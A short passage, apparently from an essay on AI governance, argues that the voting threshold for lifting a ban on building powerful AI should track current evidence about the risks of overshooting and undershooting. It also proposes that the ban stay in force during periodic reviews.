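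The threshold should therefore depend on current evidence about the two mistakes. If researchers learned how to reliably correct or shut down a powerful AI system, overshooting might become only as harmful as undershooting, and a simple majority would be enough. A ban could require its members to reconsider the ratio every few years. They would need to agree in advance that the ban would stay in force during the debate, because otherwise a developer that wanted to build could escape the ban by prolonging the debate.
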